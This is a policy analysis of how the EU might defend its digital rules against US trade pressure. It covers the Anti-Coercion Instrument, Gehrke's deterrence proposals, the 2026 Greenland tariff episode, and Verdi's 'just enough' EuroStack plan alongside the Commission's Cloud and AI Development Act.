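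Berggren takes the opposite view to Vallee and Amiel. He thinks the Commission should neither step up enforcement in response to trade threats nor offer to relax it in negotiations, because the EU's reputation for the rule of law is worth more than the leverage. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warns that bias towards stricter or more lenient enforcement weakens the rules and distorts competition, and considers moving enforcement to an independent agency. The Commission would lose a means of retaliation, but its officials could truthfully tell Washington that they had no power to trade a fine for lower tariffs.

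Berggren has the better argument, since the ACI allows the EU to retaliate openly by restricting American services, without alleging that any company broke the DMA. The ACI regulation does require the Commission to coordinate its measures with action under other EU laws, but the examples given are funding and access to research programmes. The Commission can still fine a company under the DMA only if that company has breached it.

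### Gehrke's proposals and the problem of divided governments

Gehrke's own recommendations concern how the EU makes decisions. He proposes a published doctrine on how and why Europe would use its economic power, even where this means challenging international trade rules. He also proposes a "deterrence tsar", modelled on Michel Barnier's role leading the Brexit talks for the EU, who would coordinate the response across trade, finance, digital policy and regulation and report directly to the Commission president. The tsar would also map Europe's dependencies and leverage, since that knowledge is now scattered across the Commission and national capitals.

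Third, willing governments would form a steering group, perhaps France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, with Britain as an associate. This would help with preparation but would not bypass reluctant members. Trade policy belongs to the EU as a whole, so the group could not impose tariffs on its own.

Gehrke's fourth proposal is a faster ACI. The tsar could trigger an emergency procedure with a fixed deadline, such as 72 hours. He would also widen the definition of coercion to include digital sabotage, cyberattacks on individual companies, political destabilisation and attacks on democratic processes. The current definition covers only measures affecting trade or investment, so the American visa bans of December 2025 probably fall outside it.

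The last proposal is a solidarity fund to compensate countries and industries that suffer most from foreign pressure or from the EU's own retaliation. Grants and cheap loans would help vulnerable industries find other suppliers. The idea is sensible, but Gehrke would finance the fund partly from digital fines. The EU would then have a direct financial interest in fining American companies, which is close to what Trump alleges when he calls the fines extortion.

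Compensation matters because coercion often hits only a few countries. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, counts 27 public episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The countries most exposed never formed the majority that the ACI requires. The broadest episode involved seven member states, and 12 do not appear in the count. A tariff over the DMA would probably hit all 27 member states, which should make agreement easier, but governments facing a general tariff in 2025 still disagreed about strategy.

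By late 2026 two of Gehrke's ideas had gained support. The Commission planned to present a solidarity mechanism in December for countries facing coercion or trade retaliation, according to GTPO. Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026) reported that France and Germany had called for a rapid-response measure against the use of trade as a weapon. Much of this activity concerned China. *欧盟对华憋新招* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, described a draft plan for tariffs on certain products where China supplies more than 40% of EU imports. The Commission could impose the tariffs unless a qualified majority of governments objected. Reluctant governments would therefore have to organise to stop them, whereas under the ACI they need only withhold their votes.

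Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) reply in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion, but they doubt whether governments can agree to use it. Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, which proposes that the Commission alone should decide whether coercion exists, while governments keep control over countermeasures. This looks more useful than a 72-hour deadline. Ministers who don't want to confront Washington can refuse in three days as easily as in ten weeks, but under Schaupp's plan they could no longer block a finding of coercion.

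### Escalation and military dependence

Escalation dominance means that one side can keep intensifying a dispute and expect to suffer less than the other at every step. Trump claimed this advantage when a reporter asked about European retaliation: "They can try. But they can't." If he is right, the US would answer each European countermeasure with a worse one, and the EU would do better not to retaliate.

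Sigl-Glöckner (2026), who builds on Gehrke's list, concedes that Europe cannot match American power but finds that it has considerably more leverage than people assume. The study focuses on effects people would feel, such as lost jobs, higher prices and shrinking retirement savings. To deter Washington, the EU only has to make the first round of a trade war painful enough, even if it could not win the whole war. But Washington has to believe that the EU would carry out its threats. In 2025 the EU approved countermeasures and then suspended them, and Lutnick made his demand despite the ACI.

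The EU also has less risky options. EPC's *Coercive bargaining* recommends playing for time while American tariffs hurt Americans, and preparing a single coordinated retaliation together with terms for a deal. The EU could also compensate the industries that Washington targets, without retaliating. This would cost public money but reduce the pressure to give way, and it would avoid escalating the dispute.

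Europe's military dependence is the harder problem. Gehrke's brief covers only economic and technological options, not intelligence sharing or American access to European bases and airspace. IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* (2026) describes Europe as dependent on the United States for security, with market power the one asset it undoubtedly has. Verdi calls European retaliation improbable because of this dependence. In September 2025 he said the worst case would be an American decision to link support for Ukraine to the EU's digital rules.

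The ACI would be little help in that case. A cut in military aid or intelligence for Ukraine probably does not count as a measure affecting trade or investment, so the procedure might never begin. Even if it did, restrictions on American cloud companies would not replace the lost intelligence. The Trump administration knows that few European governments would put Ukraine's defence at risk to save the DMA.

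### The Greenland tariffs

On 17 January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that were sending troops to Greenland. The tariffs would be 10% from 1 February and 25% by 1 June unless the countries supported an American purchase of the island, according to CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire*. Six of the eight are EU members. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) said it was hard to think of a clearer case of economic coercion and urged the EU to be ready to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI).

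Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump withdrew the threat and announced a vague deal with Mark Rutte, the head of NATO. EU leaders no longer had a tariff threat to answer when they held an emergency summit on 22 January, and they tried to calm the rhetoric, DW (2026) reported.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked* (2026) reports that many officials in Brussels concluded that pushing back works. According to IENE's *Greenland Galvanizes Europe to Confront New US Reality*, European leaders thought Trump had retreated partly because they had treated Greenland's status as non-negotiable, after taking a softer line in the 2025 trade talks. The Greenland dispute is the best evidence so far for Gehrke's approach.

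The Greenland episode is weaker evidence for the ACI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes an immediate negative reaction inside the United States as well as abroad, because an American attack on Greenland would have meant the end of NATO. The EU also had a quicker way to retaliate. It had suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods after the Turnberry deal, and that suspension was due to end in early February. If fear of retaliation moved Trump at all, those tariffs probably mattered more than the ACI.

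The timing shows why Gehrke wants a faster procedure. Trump gave 15 days' notice, while the Council may take eight weeks just to find that coercion exists. The regulation lets the EU adopt countermeasures against a threat and start them on the day the threatened tariff takes effect, but only after completing the earlier steps.

Greenland was also easier to unite around than competition rules for app stores, because the threat concerned an ally's territory and divided Americans. A government willing to accept tariffs to support Denmark may not accept them to uphold a fine on Google.

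The EU had still not used the ACI by October 2026, according to *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国？* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 中华网. The Greenland retreat did not end American threats over digital policy. Five months later, Trump threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes, and China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026) reported that the EU did not give way.

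## Would less dependence on American technology protect EU rules?

Less dependence would protect the EU's digital rules against some American threats, but not against tariffs, the threat Washington has used most often. In late 2025 Giorgos Verdi argued in ECFR's *Get over your X* that the EU should build enough technology of its own to withstand an American cut-off. In June 2026 the Commission proposed laws with a similar aim, following Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. The Parliament and the Council were still working on them in November. Under either Verdi's plan or the Commission's, much of the new technology would not exist before about 2030.

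### How dependence could become pressure

Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied about 70% of Europe's cloud computing (processing power, storage and software that customers rent over a network) in 2025, according to Verdi's figures. Nvidia had a near-monopoly on AI chips, and Starlink, the network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, had one on satellite internet.

The US government can order American technology companies to stop serving a customer. Verdi gives two precedents. During talks over Ukraine's minerals, American officials threatened to cut the country off from Starlink, and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions. The court has since replaced Microsoft with Open Desk, a European open-source alternative, according to CEPA. Neither case concerned EU law, but the US could easily use the same method against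 the DMA. It could make cloud services or chip deliveries conditional on weakening the law, or sanction the officials who enforce it and so cut them off from their email.

Microsoft says it would go to court against an order to shut down its European cloud, and Amazon has announced a "European Sovereign Cloud" under local control. Verdi doubts that these measures would be enough, because American companies must obey American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that these companies store abroad, and export controls can apply to foreign manufacturers that use American components.

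Verdi expects the danger to outlast Trump. In his last weeks in office, President Biden adopted a rule limiting how many American AI chips certain countries could import, including some EU members. Biden wanted to keep chips from reaching China and had no quarrel with the countries affected, so they had nothing to bargain with. The Trump administration later dropped the rule. The episode shows that a president friendly to Europe may restrict its supplies, but not that such a president would do so to change the DSA.

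*Sovereignty without borders*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes a June 2026 workshop where officials, researchers and industry representatives disagreed about how likely a cut-off is. Some pointed out that individual countries had lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments, without bringing down global finance. Others thought this understated the risk, since American and European law already conflict over police access to data. A country that loses access can also be harmed even if the wider system keeps working.

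### The "Liberation Day 2.0" scenario

Verdi's brief opens with an imagined crisis that runs from November 2026 into 2027. The crisis is named after the day in April 2025 when Trump announced his general tariffs.

| Event in the scenario | Closest real event by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2026: an executive order lets Trump limit or shut down American digital services abroad, citing European digital policies and taxes | Trump appears to have issued no such order |
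| Early 2027: the US sanctions Romanian prosecutors over free speech, and American companies suspend their accounts | The visa bans of December 2025, which restrict travel and not digital services |
| Early 2027: AI chips need individual export licences, and the EU can get an exemption only by dropping digital rules | Trump's threat of August 2025 to restrict chip exports, and Lutnick's offer of lower metal duties for softer rules |
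| No date: the administration declares that Apple and Meta will not pay their €700 million in fines, and announces a law against complying with EU digital rules | Trump's promise of July 2026 that EU penalties "will be entirely reversed" |

The order at the centre of the scenario therefore seems not to have been issued in the month given, and the later events are not yet due. Verdi was right that Washington would propose relief for Europe in return for weaker rules. But the administration has mostly used tariffs to apply pressure, and it had already offered such a bargain over steel before the brief came out.

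Less dependence on American technology would protect the EU only against threats to withhold that technology. A European cloud industry would not have lowered the steel duties or stopped a Section 301 case, since tariffs hurt exporters of goods whatever software their governments use. But the Commission might enforce EU rules more confidently if it is held back partly by fear of a cut-off.

### "Just enough" technology

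The EuroStack is a proposed set of European alternatives at each layer of digital technology. The layers depend on one another, as AI models need cloud computing, which needs chips. Critics object that owning every layer would be ruinously expensive. Verdi agrees and proposes "just enough" capability to escape the most dangerous dependencies.

He sets three limits on the project. European products should compete alongside American ones, because replacing a foreign oligopoly with a European one would create new problems. They should come first in critical state functions such as defence and public administration, while farming, education and tourism could keep using American services at lower risk. Public money should go to the layers most open to foreign pressure. Europe can leave network equipment for later, for example, because it already has Nokia and Ericsson.

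Verdi uses the rules to choose four priorities: space, chips, cloud computing and AI. Starlink had about 8,000 satellites in 2025, while the EU's planned IRIS² network would have 290 and would not operate before 2031. Verdi wants public space funding to rise from less than €12 billion in 2023 to €60 billion within two to five years, and a European reusable rocket after that.

Europe has ASML, the leading maker of chip-production equipment, but less than 10% of world chip manufacturing and about 1% of chip design. The EU had aimed for 20% of manufacturing by 2030, but its auditors forecast 11.3%. Verdi would concentrate first on the older types of chip that European carmakers and other industrial firms mostly buy. That would reduce dependence on China more than on Nvidia.

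### Cloud computing

European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025, according to Verdi. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the share had already reached 15% in 2022 and has not changed since. European companies have thus kept pace with a fast-growing market since 2022, but have not regained the share they lost.

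The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. To explain this, Verdi cites the technology expert Bert Hubert, who compares the American providers to IKEA. Customers find everything they need in one place, from storage and email to AI tools, and nobody wants a provider that offers less. Using several services from one provider also makes it harder to leave.

Verdi's first remedy is to designate the dominant cloud providers as gatekeepers under the DMA, so that they could not favour their own services or tie cloud access to other products. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate two providers, and a third into whether the DMA suits the cloud market. By June 2026 it had designated none. The remedy is somewhat circular, because it relies on enforcing the law that dependence is supposed to endanger. It would also give Washington another reason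 to complain about the treatment of American business.

He also wants mandatory rules reserving sensitive uses, such as defence and public administration, for European operators. For other uses, public bodies would have to meet "buy European" quotas. EU governments spend about €2.5 trillion a year on procurement, so even a small share would give European providers large, steady customers. Some national officials worry that this would breach world trade rules. Verdi answers that the rules exempt purchases "indispensable for national security", but that exemption covers a defence ministry's purchases much more clearly than a town hall's email system.

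### AI models and computing power

The Commission plans "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Verdi wrote in 2025 that these and France's planned data centres would together provide only 2% of the world's AI computing power by 2027. He proposes raising this share to 5% within two to five years and 10% within five to ten. This would let European organisations run some models on local machines and train specialised ones for government, defence and critical industries.

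The Commission has since set a different target of tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of roughly 17 to 25% a year. But this covers all data centres, not only those for AI, and Europe's share of the world total will rise only if capacity elsewhere grows more slowly.

Verdi called the French company Mistral "Europe's last hope" in AI models. It had about 2% of the market for large language models, which power chatbots, and trailed its American competitors on tests of ability. Estonia and Greece had hired OpenAI for their education systems, and the European Parliament used Anthropic's Claude for its archives. Mistral later released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The strongest public models in December were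 still American.

The release fits Verdi's advice that Europe should specialise in open-source AI and give it a major share of public AI funding. Once a government has downloaded an open-source model, no foreign company can switch it off. This also applies to Chinese and American models, so Europe may need its own computers more urgently than its own AI developers, such as Mistral. But foreign models have other drawbacks. A participant in the Atlantic Council workshop described a European government that tried one and found unexpected biases.

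Even if Europe had 10% of the world's computing power, that capacity would probably run on American chips, at least at first. Chips already installed in Europe would keep working after an export ban, which would give the EU time to respond, but it would still need a supplier to add or replace chips.

### The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission's package of June 2026 contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a second Chips Act, together with strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in energy. Blancato, in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*, explains that CADA would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels:

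- Level 1 sets basic requirements, which the big American providers would meet.
- Level 2 is stricter but could admit American providers' "sovereign clouds" if a European partner holds the majority.
- Level 3 excludes American providers unless the Commission grants an exception.
- Level 4 requires full EU control and would cover about 1% of public-sector data, for uses such as defence.

Member states would assess their own risks and decide which services need which level. This resembles Verdi's rule of starting with the most sensitive uses, but the proposal is weaker than his plan. It would let public buyers give credit for value added in the EU but would not set a "buy European" quota. Blancato attributes the lack of a quota to fear of American retaliation. France wanted a European preference, while Germany preferred a more inclusive approach. The Commission is more ambitious than Verdi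 on chips, since it wants a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. Blancato expects only a modest increase in manufacturing.

American business groups and European campaigners both dislike CADA, for opposite reasons. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, complain that it would restrict public contracts by nationality, raising prices and slowing innovation. Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it is more likely to preserve the status quo. They find that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, and that American companies could compete for level 2 too. If their figures are right, the Chamber exaggerates how much business its members would lose.

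Warso and Irion also point to a weakness. The Commission could recognise a foreign country after the law takes effect, which would open level 3 to that country's companies. Washington could then also demand recognition in trade talks, and the Commission could grant it as a concession.

CADA was not yet law in December 2026. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the text and can still change it. CEPA expected the Parliament to toughen the package and thought national governments might weaken it.

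### Cost, quality and time

CEPA cites estimates that replacing all of Europe's foreign technology would cost between €3 trillion and €5 trillion. Verdi's "just enough" plan is smaller, but he gives no total cost, so nobody can say whether it is affordable. Blancato puts the Commission's data centre plans at €300 billion by 2036 and its advanced chip plans at €120 billion in public and private money. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, asks in its opinion *Cloud and AI Development Act* for financing to be "secured rather than assumed" and questions whether Europe will generate enough electricity.

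Some of the new money may also strengthen the American companies. CADA would create zones where data centres get permits faster. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, warns that a few large firms could crowd out smaller ones in these zones. Blancato worries that the American providers could do this, since they are already spending hundreds of billions on data centres in Europe and elsewhere.

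European services may be worse. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy* quotes Latvia's economy minister, who thinks most European companies do not operate at the level of their American counterparts, and adds that some are more vulnerable to security breaches. Verdi limits the damage by leaving most of the economy free to buy American services, but he would first move defence and public administration to European ones, where a breach would do the most harm. Lithuania's economy minister regards American cybersecurity as part of the country's protection against Russia. A Russian cyberattack on Lithuania may well be more likely than an American shutdown.

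The foundation also describes a German-backed alternative, "Made with Europe", which would pool efforts with countries such as Canada, Britain and Norway. This would spread the cost, though the partners would have to agree on who pays and who leads.

Time is a harder problem for the plan than money. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The EU could change its procurement rules by then, but the satellites, the reusable rocket and most of the computing power would arrive later. The case for building them therefore depends on Verdi's claim that the risk will outlast Trump. The main evidence for that claim is Biden's chip rule.

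### American retaliation and the Galileo precedent

Verdi expects Washington to object and doubts that Europe could retaliate. Verdi recommends that the EU adopt the measures quietly, without saying much about dependence on American technology or even using the word EuroStack. If that fails, the EU could offer concessions, such as helping the United States keep its lead in advanced chips and AI computing.

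The quiet approach has already failed. CEPA reports that Commission officials called the launch of the June package "Technology Independence Day". The US Chamber of Commerce published its objections within two weeks. Leaving out a "buy European" quota may have softened the reaction, but it did not prevent the charge of discrimination.

Verdi cites Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, as a precedent for concessions. In the early 2000s, Washington objected that one of Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a military GPS signal, so American forces could not jam the Galileo signal without harming the GPS one. The EU agreed in 2004 to change the signal and went on to build the system.

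This advice is in tension with Torreblanca's warning, also published by ECFR, that concessions invite more demands. The two are compatible if the EU concedes something other than its laws and gains time in return to build its own technology. But Verdi's examples suit that purpose poorly. In his scenario, Washington withholds advanced chips, and the EU's promise at Turnberry to buy American AI chips did not prevent Trump's August threat.

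Galileo was an easier case because the Americans had a specific military objection, which an engineering change could remove. Their objection to CADA is that it would take customers away from American companies. The EU also got something lasting for its concession on Galileo, since Washington could not take back satellites that Europe had built and launched, whereas it can reverse a tariff cut.
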